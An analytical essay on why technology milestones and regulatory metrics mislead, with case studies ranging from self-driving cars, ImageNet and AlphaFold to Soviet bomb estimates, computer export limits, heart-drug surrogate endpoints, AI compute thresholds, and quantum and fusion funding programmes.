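In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should drive themselves by 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered prizes to speed up development. In its first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, the best car covered 7.4 miles of a desert course about 140 miles long. In the second, in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize, finishing in just under seven hours at an average of 19 miles an hour.

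That was about an 18-fold improvement in 19 months, and the technology did lead to a product. Sebastian Thrun, who ran the Stanford team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a paid driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

The people who misread the race to build driverless cars were mostly wrong about the timing. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Companies had spent about $16 billion on driverless cars by the end of 2019, according to the technology news site The Information. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise and stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

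DARPA had given each team the route as a list of GPS points two hours before the start. The course had no pedestrians, traffic lights or oncoming cars, and DARPA paused vehicles to let others pass safely. What remained was handling other road users and rare events, and then proving that the cars did so safely. Researchers at the RAND Corporation worked out in 2016 how much driving the proof would take. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive

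3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. (The 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 20, which corresponds to a 5% chance of being wrong.) That is about two million times the length of the 2005 race.

Waymo reported in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had passed 250,000 a week in October 2025. Uber's customers took about 270 million trips a week worldwide in the second half of 2025, so Waymo's weekly rides were about 0.15% of Uber's. Twenty years after the race, driverless taxis are an established business in some cities but a tiny part of the world's taxi trade.

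### Two results that kept their promise

These four cases were chosen because they went wrong, which limits what anyone can learn from them. If 90% of all famous demonstrations used a simplified task, about 90% of the failures would have used one too, even if simplification had nothing to do with failing. Finding out which features matter requires comparing the failures with successes.

ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The organisers gave entrants 1.2 million labelled pictures to learn from and kept the labels of the test pictures secret. A program could make five guesses per picture, and an error was counted only if all five were wrong. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto reached 15.3% with a neural network, a program that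 learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%.

Google bought the three researchers' company for $44 million and had the method running in its photo search about six months later. Neural networks soon took over image recognition. In 2019 researchers at Berkeley collected new test pictures by the original procedure and found that programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them. But programs that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, so the contest had still rewarded the better methods. In 2015 the organisers barred a Baidu team for a year for using many accounts to test its program on the pictures with secret labels far more often than the rules allowed.

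CASP, held every two years since 1994, tests programs that predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. The organisers use proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answer. The main score, GDT, is the average of four percentages: the shares of amino acids that the program places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. A prediction with shares of 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% scores 89.5. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, regards about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, compared with just under 60 for the best program two years earlier.

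Eight months later DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published about 350,000 predicted structures, and a year after that, more than 200 million. Biologists now routinely look up predicted structures.

| Result | Was the test unseen? | How close was the task to the use? | Time to the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM, 1954 | No | Far: real texts have no fixed patterns | Decades |
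| Ignition forecasts, 2005–10 | There was no test, only simulation | – | 12 years after the first target date |
| Watson, 2011 | Yes | Far: records and treatment, not clues | Never in cancer care |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | Yes, until two hours before | Partly: no traffic | 15 years |
| ImageNet, 2012 | Yes | Near: sorting photographs | Months |
| CASP, 2020 | Yes | The same task | Months |

Hidden test data would have exposed the Georgetown demonstration, but it doesn't distinguish good signals from bad ones, because Watson and the desert racers also faced unseen tests. The other two features distinguish them better. ImageNet and CASP tested nearly the same task that users wanted done, and little remained afterwards except to run the program on more pictures or proteins. Anyone could also check the output against a photograph or a laboratory measurement.

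The same result can be a good sign for one use and a poor one for another, because the number of remaining steps differs. In 2020 Google researchers described a trial in Thai clinics of a program, built on methods descended from ImageNet, that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The program rejected 21% of the images as too poor to grade, partly because nurses took them in badly lit rooms. An investor who took AlphaFold's score to mean that new medicines were close would have made the same mistake as Watson's backers. Knowing a protein's shape helps at the start of drug development, but about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials still fail.

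Anyone who fills in such a table today knows how each project turned out, which can bias their judgement of how many steps remained. What outsiders said at the time provides a partial check. Other translation researchers were dismissive in 1954, JASON doubted the ignition date in 2005, and CASP's independent assessors recognised AlphaFold's success at once. But people remember the sceptics who were right better than those who were wrong, so this check is biased too.

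The verdict also depends on its date. Someone who drew up the list in 2015 would have counted NIF and the desert race as failures, and someone who drew it up in 1990 would have included machine translation. A fair estimate of how often headline results mislead would have to start from a list fixed in advance, such as every winner of a government technology prize in one decade, and follow each entry for the same number of years.

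## Which metrics have misled regulators and governments?

American intelligence analysts predicted the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came because they judged the programme by its uranium supply. US officials restricted exports of computers above a set speed, which ordinary desktop machines soon passed. Doctors trusted a heartbeat measurement, but in a trial of heart attack patients the drugs that improved it more than doubled the death rate. California published a reliability figure for self-driving cars that the companies could largely set themselves. AI laws now rely on the amount of computing used to train a model, and some capable models already fall below the legal threshold.

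Funders can drop a measure they no longer trust, but governments often write measures into law, where they can last for years after specialists have given up on them.

### Uranium and the Soviet bomb

In October 1946 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would develop an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Further analysis made the estimate worse, as the agency gave more and more weight to 1953 (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). In July 1948 its director, Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date remotely possible and mid-1953 the most probable (Hillenkoetter 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*).

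The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, ten months before the supposed earliest date. The CIA had repeated the mid-1953 estimate five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, analysts repeated it again about three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced the explosion.

Uranium looked like a good basis for an estimate because every bomb needs it and geologists could apparently measure it. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while Soviet ore was often 1% or 2%. The Soviet shortage was real at first. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that the secret police counted only 430 tons of available ore in spring 1945, and that the lack of uranium stalled the bomb programme for the first few postwar years. Mines in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet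 zone of Germany then relieved the shortage. By July 1949 the State Department put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 came from outside the Soviet Union. Uranium was no longer the bottleneck, but the estimate was still mid-1953.

The analysts had evidence that contradicted their uranium figures. From late 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld in East Germany reported that his factory was making very pure calcium, which can extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much pure calcium. Shipping papers showed railway cars of it going to a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures. Steury writes that this much calcium could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium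 metal a month.

In a June 1947 report, CIA analysts accepted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected that conclusion because the estimated reserves, about 2,700 tons in all, could not support a project of that size. The reserve estimate was wrong, and the calcium was evidence of the error. The analysts decided instead that the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor like Chicago Pile-1. They concluded that the Soviets could not have a bomb before January 1950, 31 months after the report, even if they matched the American pace. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from Chicago Pile-1 to the Trinity test.

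By July 1949 the State Department had pointed to another bottleneck, heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. It wrote that the Soviets could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they used only heavy-water reactors. It could not rule out a graphite reactor, but it had not heard even a rumour that the Soviets had graphite of the right purity. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains. Soviet scientists had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

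The error had causes besides the uranium estimates. The analysts based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviets had spies inside it, the published Smyth report, captured German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The CIA believed until at least 1950 that the spying had not helped the Soviets. It also gave the Soviet bomb little attention, since none of the roughly 80 estimates that the responsible office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to it. But Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed the uranium estimates in particular. A month after the test he complained of an "almost total failure" of intelligence based entirely on prewar geology.

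### Computer speed as an export limit

From the early 1990s the United States rated computers for export by millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). To keep fast computers away from weapons designers, it required companies to get a licence before selling a machine above a set limit to countries such as China and Russia. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records how the limit moved.

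| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 | exports in general |
| 1996 | 7,000 | civilian buyers in countries of concern |
| 1999 | 12,300 | the same |
| 2000 | 28,000 | all buyers in countries of concern |
| 2001 | 85,000 | the same |
| 2002 | 190,000 | the same |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years but still lagged behind the market. In July 1999 the commerce secretary, William Daley, held up a Sony PlayStation at the White House and warned that the next version would need a licence under the existing rules (Sanger, 1999, *U.S. Relaxes the Limits on Exports of High-Speed Computers*). By 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

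A buyer could also get round the limit by linking many small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that clusters of ordinary parts had reached 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Government and industry experts told the auditors that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid basis for licensing. However, officials at the Los Alamos laboratory said that clusters were harder to run than to build, so they were not a full substitute for a supercomputer.

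MTOPS also poorly measured what it was meant to measure. It counted the short calculations that cheap chips do for sound and video, which overstated the chips' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also rated a group of ordinary processors as equal to a vector supercomputer, a specialised machine that applies one instruction to many numbers at once. Vector supercomputers were more useful to weapons laboratories.

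Even a perfect measure of computer speed would have been a partial guide to danger. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Simulating a nuclear explosion well takes secret data from real tests, so speed was a bottleneck mainly for the few countries that had already tested weapons. Russia, one of them, reportedly evaded export rules to install 16 IBM computers at Sarov, where it does nuclear weapons research.

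Specialists had seen most of this early. A government-commissioned Stanford study called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995. Congress still wrote the measure into law in 1997 and required the president to justify every change in a report. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls, which lacked a meaningful standard, but that law required him to keep them.

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, replaced the measure with a count of high-precision calculations (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The new formula multiplied a computer's peak speed by 0.9 for a vector machine and 0.3 for any other, and the limit on the result was 0.75 trillion operations a second. An ordinary cluster therefore needed a licence above a peak speed of 2.5 trillion operations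 a second, and a vector machine above about 0.83 trillion.

The new formula was a better measure, but GAO criticised how officials had chosen the limit. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that they had not documented their reasons for choosing 0.75 and had relied partly on a public list of supercomputers whose owners report their own results. Of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 no longer needed a licence. The Defense Department replied that assessing every military use was impractical and that such machines become obsolete in three to six years. GAO answered that computers the Pentagon considers obsolete may still be useful in weapons programmes elsewhere.

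### Chips built to fit the rules

The same bureau had this problem again with AI chips, when a manufacturer designed products around its limits. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same calculating speed but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same with the faster H100, calling that version the H800.

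In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped interconnect bandwidth from the rule. Export Compliance Daily quotes its reason, which was that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI. The bureau kept the limit on speed, which it measures as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. To "preempt future workarounds", it added a limit on performance density, which is speed divided by chip area. A lower tier of the rule covers chips with a speed score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and smaller, denser chips with a speed score of at least 1,600.

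Nvidia then made the H20, which scores about 2,370, 1% below the threshold. Its density was also low enough to avoid the other restriction. The H20 was much weaker for training, so the rule did have an effect. But it had faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often limits a chip when it runs a finished model. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, citing its memory and interconnect bandwidth. Three months later Nvidia said it had assurances that licences would be granted.

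Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on such rentals in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that data centres now need a licence if they use advanced chips to supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on.

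The controls moved from what a chip can do to who uses it. The user's identity is closer to what the government cares about, but it is harder to check because an inspector can test a chip in a laboratory but has to rely on records to learn who rented it.

### Heartbeats and deaths

A measure can predict an outcome well and still be a useless or even harmful target for treatment. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of these patients drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting fewer deaths.

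The US government-funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that reasoning. Researchers first gave each patient a drug and kept those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Judged by the proxy, the drug worked for all of them, so some doctors thought it unethical to give any of them a placebo.

In 1989 the organisers stopped the part of the trial testing encainide and flecainide because too many patients on these drugs were dying. Echt and colleagues published the full figures in 1991, covering an average of ten months of follow-up.

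| Cause of death | On the drugs (755 patients) | On placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The drugs seem to have slowed electrical signals through the heart in a way that made fatal rhythms more likely, especially when the muscle was short of blood. The extra beats were probably more a sign of a damaged heart than a cause of death, so removing them did not remove the danger. In the first two weeks of treatment with a third drug, moricizine, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

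The drugs were already on the market. The journalist Thomas Moore estimated in *Deadly Medicine* (1995) that they and similar drugs had killed about 50,000 Americans. He extrapolated from CAST to patients the trial didn't study, so his figure could be far off, but given the number of prescriptions, the drugs probably killed thousands.

Drug regulators still use measures of this kind, called surrogate endpoints, because waiting for deaths can take years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now separates them by the strength of the evidence. It accepts lower blood pressure as grounds for full approval, because trials of many drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Under a rule it created in 1992, the FDA can grant accelerated approval if a surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the company then has to run a trial that measures the benefit itself.

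The second, confirming trial is the weak point, since a company has little reason to hurry it once the drug is on sale. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 because it reduced births before 37 weeks. In 2019, results from a trial of about 1,700 women showed that it helped neither mothers nor babies, but the FDA didn't withdraw it until 2023. A December 2022 law lets the agency require the confirming trial to be under way before approval, makes companies report progress every six months, and speeds up withdrawal.

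### Disengagements of self-driving cars

From 2015, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to record every disengagement, a moment when the technology failed or safety required the human driver to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the totals each year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The companies strongly influenced both numbers. They chose the roads, and a mile on an empty suburban street counted the same as a mile in central San Francisco. They also judged which driver takeovers had been necessary for safety, and only those counted. Baidu reported one disengagement every 206 miles in 2018 and one every 18,050 miles in 2019, an 88-fold improvement that put it ahead of Waymo, which reported one every 13,219. But Baidu's 2019 figure came from only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. With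 so few events, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles, so it was impossible to tell from the data which company was ahead, even if both had counted in the same way.

Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles for 2022, a far lower rate than Waymo's. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month. Cruise's disengagement rate came from cars with a safety driver on board and did not measure how a car would behave after a collision.

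The incentives could also make testing more dangerous, because a driver who knows that the company wants a low number may wait too long before taking the wheel. Waymo and Cruise both said publicly that the figure was a poor measure of safety, and Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt said so while his company ranked near the top.

The DMV's rewritten rules, published in April 2025 and revised that December, drop the annual disengagement report. Companies instead report hard braking, cars that get stuck in the road, and system failures that affect the driving. A company can still argue about what counts as a failure, but police, bus drivers and residents can all see a stuck car. Crashes are even harder to redefine. Federal regulators have collected crash reports from these companies since 2021, though in June 2025 they extended the deadline for reporting a serious crash from one day to five.

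### Training compute in AI law

Most AI laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models deserve scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had used the same figure.

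Ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ in

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take 100,000 chips. Few companies can afford that, so the rule leaves universities and small firms alone.

Heim and Koessler set out the case for using training compute as a measure in 2024. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so they can warn a regulator before the model's abilities can be tested. Compute is also hard to hide, because a large run needs a building full of chips and as much power as a town, and the chip maker, the landlord and the electricity company all have records. It is harder to game than a benchmark score. They recommend using it only as a first filter, to select the models that regulators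 should look at more closely.

The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps changing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations could be matched with 10²⁵ after about 27 months. A fixed threshold would then cover more and more models as budgets grew, while models with a given dangerous ability could be trained with less and less compute and fall below it. MTOPS had the first problem, and clusters of small computers created a version of the second.

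Distillation widens the gap between training compute and ability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Models can also use more compute when they answer, by reasoning at length or choosing the best of many attempts, which training totals leave out.

The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrated these objections in January 2025 with its R1 model, which matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests by reasoning at length before answering. Outside estimates put the training of V3, the model R1 was built on, at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export rule.

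Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that these shifts make compute thresholds a poor predictor of risk and likely to fail. Her objection is strong against any law that treats models below the threshold as safe, but weaker against one that uses the threshold as a filter and lets regulators add models it misses. Under the European law, the Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

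Regulators have since changed how they count compute. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 include the compute used to fine-tune a model and generate synthetic training data, as well as the main training run. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute. That rule spares thousands of small firms, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than that. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

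California has also added a second measure, annual revenue. Its heaviest duties, which include publishing the capability thresholds at which a company will add safeguards, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Revenue is easy to audit and does not shrink when algorithms improve. But it is even less related to danger than compute is, and a small company with an efficient, dangerous model would escape those duties.

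## What makes a milestone worth relying on?

A milestone is worth relying on if nobody can reach it without easing the technology's bottleneck, and if it predicts something people care about outside the test. It also has to come early enough for people to act on it, and outsiders have to be able to check it. No measure of fusion, quantum computing or AI meets all four conditions, mainly because the measures closest to real use arrive last. Two US programmes try to address this, one by judging complete designs for quantum computers and the other by paying fusion companies only for verified results.

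### Seven tests

A useful milestone is based on a description of the finished system and what limits it. Without that description, people tend to track measures that already have records. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) lists six problem areas that the Department of Energy (DOE) considers common to the fusion industry: structural materials, the parts that face the plasma, confinement, the fuel cycle, the blanket that breeds tritium, and the engineering of the complete plant. Of these, energy gain records directly concern only confinement.

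A milestone's description needs numbers. Palsberg and colleagues report that IBM's roadmap aims for 2,000 logical qubits running a billion gates in 2033 or later. Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 needs 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. A machine that met IBM's target would have enough qubits for Gidney's design but would run less than a sixth of the gates it needs, so anyone worried about encryption has to follow both the qubit count and the gate count.

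A milestone should be impossible to reach without easing the bottleneck. One way to check is to imagine a clever team that wants the headline and doesn't care about the technology. It would set a factoring record by picking a number with convenient factors, and raise its SWE-bench score by training on the answers. Under Goodhart's law, such teams become likely once money depends on the measure. The 512-bit key-exchange test that Pappalardo and colleagues propose leaves far less room for such tricks.

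A milestone should also predict an outcome outside the test, and keep predicting it once people try to improve the measure. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, but the drugs that suppressed them killed patients. A young technology rarely has enough history to show whether a milestone's predictions hold up, so the next best thing is to write the prediction down and let others try to refute it. Lanes and colleagues want researchers to treat each claim of quantum advantage as a falsifiable hypothesis. They expect a series of increasingly robust demonstrations instead of one decisive result, and they don't consider a demonstration a failure if a classical program later catches up.

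Lead time matters only in comparison with how long the response takes. With cat qubits, breaking RSA-2048 would take 3.4 times as many qubits as the 512-bit test. If the number of qubits grew 1.8-fold a year, as it has in neutral-atom arrays, the gap would close in

ln 3.4 / ln 1.8 = 2.1 years.

The draft US timetable allows five years to phase out vulnerable encryption, so the test would come too late as a signal to start.

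A result should be reported with its cost, its failure rate and the human help it needed. For example, the news that an AI agent published an iPhone app leaves out that the agent made a single attempt, needed one human intervention and spent nearly all its budget checking for Apple's reply.

Outsiders should be able to check the result, preferably people who lose nothing if it fails. Self-driving companies in California decided for themselves which driver takeovers to report. In the CASP protein-prediction contest, the organisers compared predicted structures with laboratory measurements that the entrants had not seen.

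The people who adopt a measure should also write down when they will drop it, because companies, laws and long-running charts soon depend on it. US officials kept licensing computers by MTOPS for more than ten years after a government-commissioned study called it a poor benchmark. For an AI benchmark, a sensible time to drop it is when faults in the test could explain most of the remaining failures. SWE-bench Verified had reached that point by February 2026, when the best system failed about 95 of the 500 problems and OpenAI had found serious flaws in 82.

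### Why the best evidence comes last

Measures that cover more of the finished system are closer to real use, but they come later because more of the system has to exist first. Chicago Pile-1 ran more than two years before the Trinity test, but it was evidence only of a chain reaction. Plutonium from Hanford was a far better sign of a bomb, but it came only months before the test. The Remote Labor Index measures something close to what employers want to know, but by the time agents score 41% on it, they can already do a good deal of the work.

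Keeping a benchmark's tasks private makes it hard for developers to train on them, but also hard for outsiders to check the benchmark. Most of the Remote Labor Index's projects are private, so readers have to trust the people who run it.

Early warning therefore needs weaker proxies, which give false alarms. Suppose a dangerous development has a 10% chance of arriving in the next few years. An early proxy raises an alarm in 90% of the cases where the danger is coming and in 30% of the cases where it isn't. After an alarm, the probability is

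(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%.

That justifies cheap preparation but probably not stopping a project. Now suppose a second measure, closer to use, raises an alarm in 90% of real cases and only 10% of the others. If it goes off too, the probability becomes

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 75%.

The sum assumes the two measures fail for different reasons. Measures at the same distance from practical use often share faults, as the twelve AI benchmarks Zhu studied may. Measures at different distances also make it easier to locate a bottleneck. If logical error rates kept falling while QUOPS scores stayed flat, engineers would know the problem was in running whole computations, not in storing qubits.

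### Technology readiness levels

NASA began developing technology readiness levels in the 1970s to judge whether a technology was mature enough to fly. The scale now has nine levels. At level 1 scientists have observed the basic principle, at level 4 a component works in the laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in conditions like those of its intended use, and at level 9 the actual system has worked on a real mission. The US Defense Department and the European Commission later adopted the scale. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2025) reports that key fusion technologies remain at low levels and that nobody has demonstrated a tritium-breeding blanket on a large scale.

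To move up the readiness scale, a technology has to work in more realistic conditions, which a record score seldom requires. The main criticism of the scale is that engineers usually grade one component at a time, and components that work separately can fail together. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had flown without trouble on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number in a calculation that had no use after lift-off grew too large for the space the programmers had given it. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996.

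Connections also multiply faster than parts. Ten parts can have up to 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 connections. If each part works 99% of the time, all ten work at the same time 90% of the time. If each of the 45 connections also works 99% of the time, the whole system works only 0.99⁵⁵, or 58%, of the time. Few systems connect every part to every other, but grading only the parts can still miss the larger source of failure.

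In 2006 Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed a second scale, for connections, and a formula that combines the two scales into a "system readiness level". Critics objected that the levels are ranks, like places in a race, so multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. Ranks are also a poor way to forecast dates, since one step up may take a year and the next ten. Palsberg and colleagues warn that in quantum computing, too, better codes, compilers or hardware don't automatically add up to a machine that can run a useful program.

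### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA judges complete designs in an initiative that began in July 2024 to determine whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose computing value exceeds its cost. According to DARPA, a company in Stage A describes its whole machine and can receive up to $1 million. In Stage B, it sets out a research plan, the risks and the prototypes that would reduce them, for up to $15 million. In Stage C, a government team tests whether the company can build the machine as designed and run it as intended, for up to $300 million. Checking twenty concepts in Stage A costs at most $20 million, less than a tenth of one full Stage C award.

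DARPA (2025) chose nearly 20 companies for Stage A in April 2025, and DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) names 11 that had advanced by November. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered Stage C in October 2026, joining Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through a pilot programme. Seven other companies were then in Stage B and two in Stage A.

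Outsiders can't tell from these lists who has failed, because DARPA leaves out companies that are between contracts. It had evaluated more than 20 organisations and listed 15 in October. The stages aren't a ranking either, because companies joined at different times. Google's Willow chip suppressed errors far better than the IBM chip that Harper and colleagues tested. But Google joined five months after the first group and was still in Stage A.

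The initiative meets more of the seven tests than any single record does. It starts from the finished machine, has a deadline and relies on testers who don't work for the companies. But DARPA promises to report its findings only to other parts of the US government, and the public mostly learns which companies have advanced. The standard is also hard to apply, because a machine's value depends on the problems it can solve, and a better algorithm can change that without any change in hardware. Gidney's algorithm, for example, cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 by a factor of 22. DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033.

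### Paying for fusion milestones

The DOE's Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program pays companies only after verifying that they have achieved agreed results, and the companies bear at least half the cost. DOE chose eight companies in 2023, but Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025) reports that negotiations over the measures lasted until June 2024. DOE put in $46 million at first, and by June 2025 the eight had raised more than $350 million. That month DOE opened the programme to more companies, partly because so many new ones had appeared that the original eight no longer represented the field, according to Nuclear News.

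Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building the SPARC tokamak, has met five milestones, none of which required a plasma. They covered a magnet test, a licence to handle radioactive material, workforce development, and a preconceptual design and technology roadmap for ARC, the power plant that would follow SPARC. According to the company's *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*, 14 independent experts reviewed the ARC design to see whether the plant's systems could work together. The review covers integration, which readiness levels often leave out, but so far only on paper. The laser fusion company Xcimer won approval for its plant design in June 2026. In October it finalised an agreement for up to $30.5 million more, which DOE will pay as Xcimer meets further milestones, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones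 award* (2026).

DOE copied the method from a NASA programme that helped SpaceX develop a cargo ship for the International Space Station. NASA also backed Rocketplane Kistler, which could not raise enough private money. NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying the company about $32 million, roughly 4% of the $788 million it spent on the programme. It replaced the company with Orbital Sciences, whose cargo ship reached the station in 2013. The method limited the cost of backing the wrong company. In fusion, the announcements give the number of milestones met but not the number attempted, so outsiders can't work out a failure rate.

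DOE has been slower to set measures for its own research. In January 2025, GAO recommended that DOE set metrics and timelines for its fusion initiatives. That October, DOE published the first part of a road map and left the metrics for a later part, according to GAO. Marshall (2026) reports in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* that the final road map came out in June 2026, when the administration was also proposing to cut fusion funding by about $40 million.

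### Eight measures against the tests

The second column below combines the tests about the finished system and its bottleneck. The last column gives the best use of each measure and when to drop it.

| Measure | Needs the bottleneck to ease? | What it forecasts | Lead time | Cost, reliability and help | Outside check | Use, and until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target gain | Partly | How well fuel burns | Decades | Omits cost and electricity | Published, from one laboratory | Ruling plants out, until about 100 |
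| Triple product | Yes, below ignition | Gain, at the right temperature | Decades | None given | Published, from many machines | Magnetic fusion, until ignition |
| Cross-entropy score | No | Little beyond gate errors | Years | Fidelity only | Not for the largest runs | Showing that a speedup exists |
| Logical error rate | Yes | Physical qubits needed | Years | Partial; some teams discard runs | Partial | Error correction, until machines run long programs |
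| SWE-bench | No | Order of models | None left | One attempt, no help | Yes, but answers are public | Dropped by OpenAI in 2026 |
| Time horizon | Partly | Pace of progress | Months to years | Reliability given | Partial; many tasks private | The trend, while some tasks stay too hard |
| Remote Labor Index | Yes | Freelance work agents can do | Little | Acceptance rate, no help | Partial; most projects private | Present ability, until saturation |
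| Training compute | No | Ability, loosely | Months before release | Cost can be estimated | Chip and power records | Choosing models to test, with yearly review |

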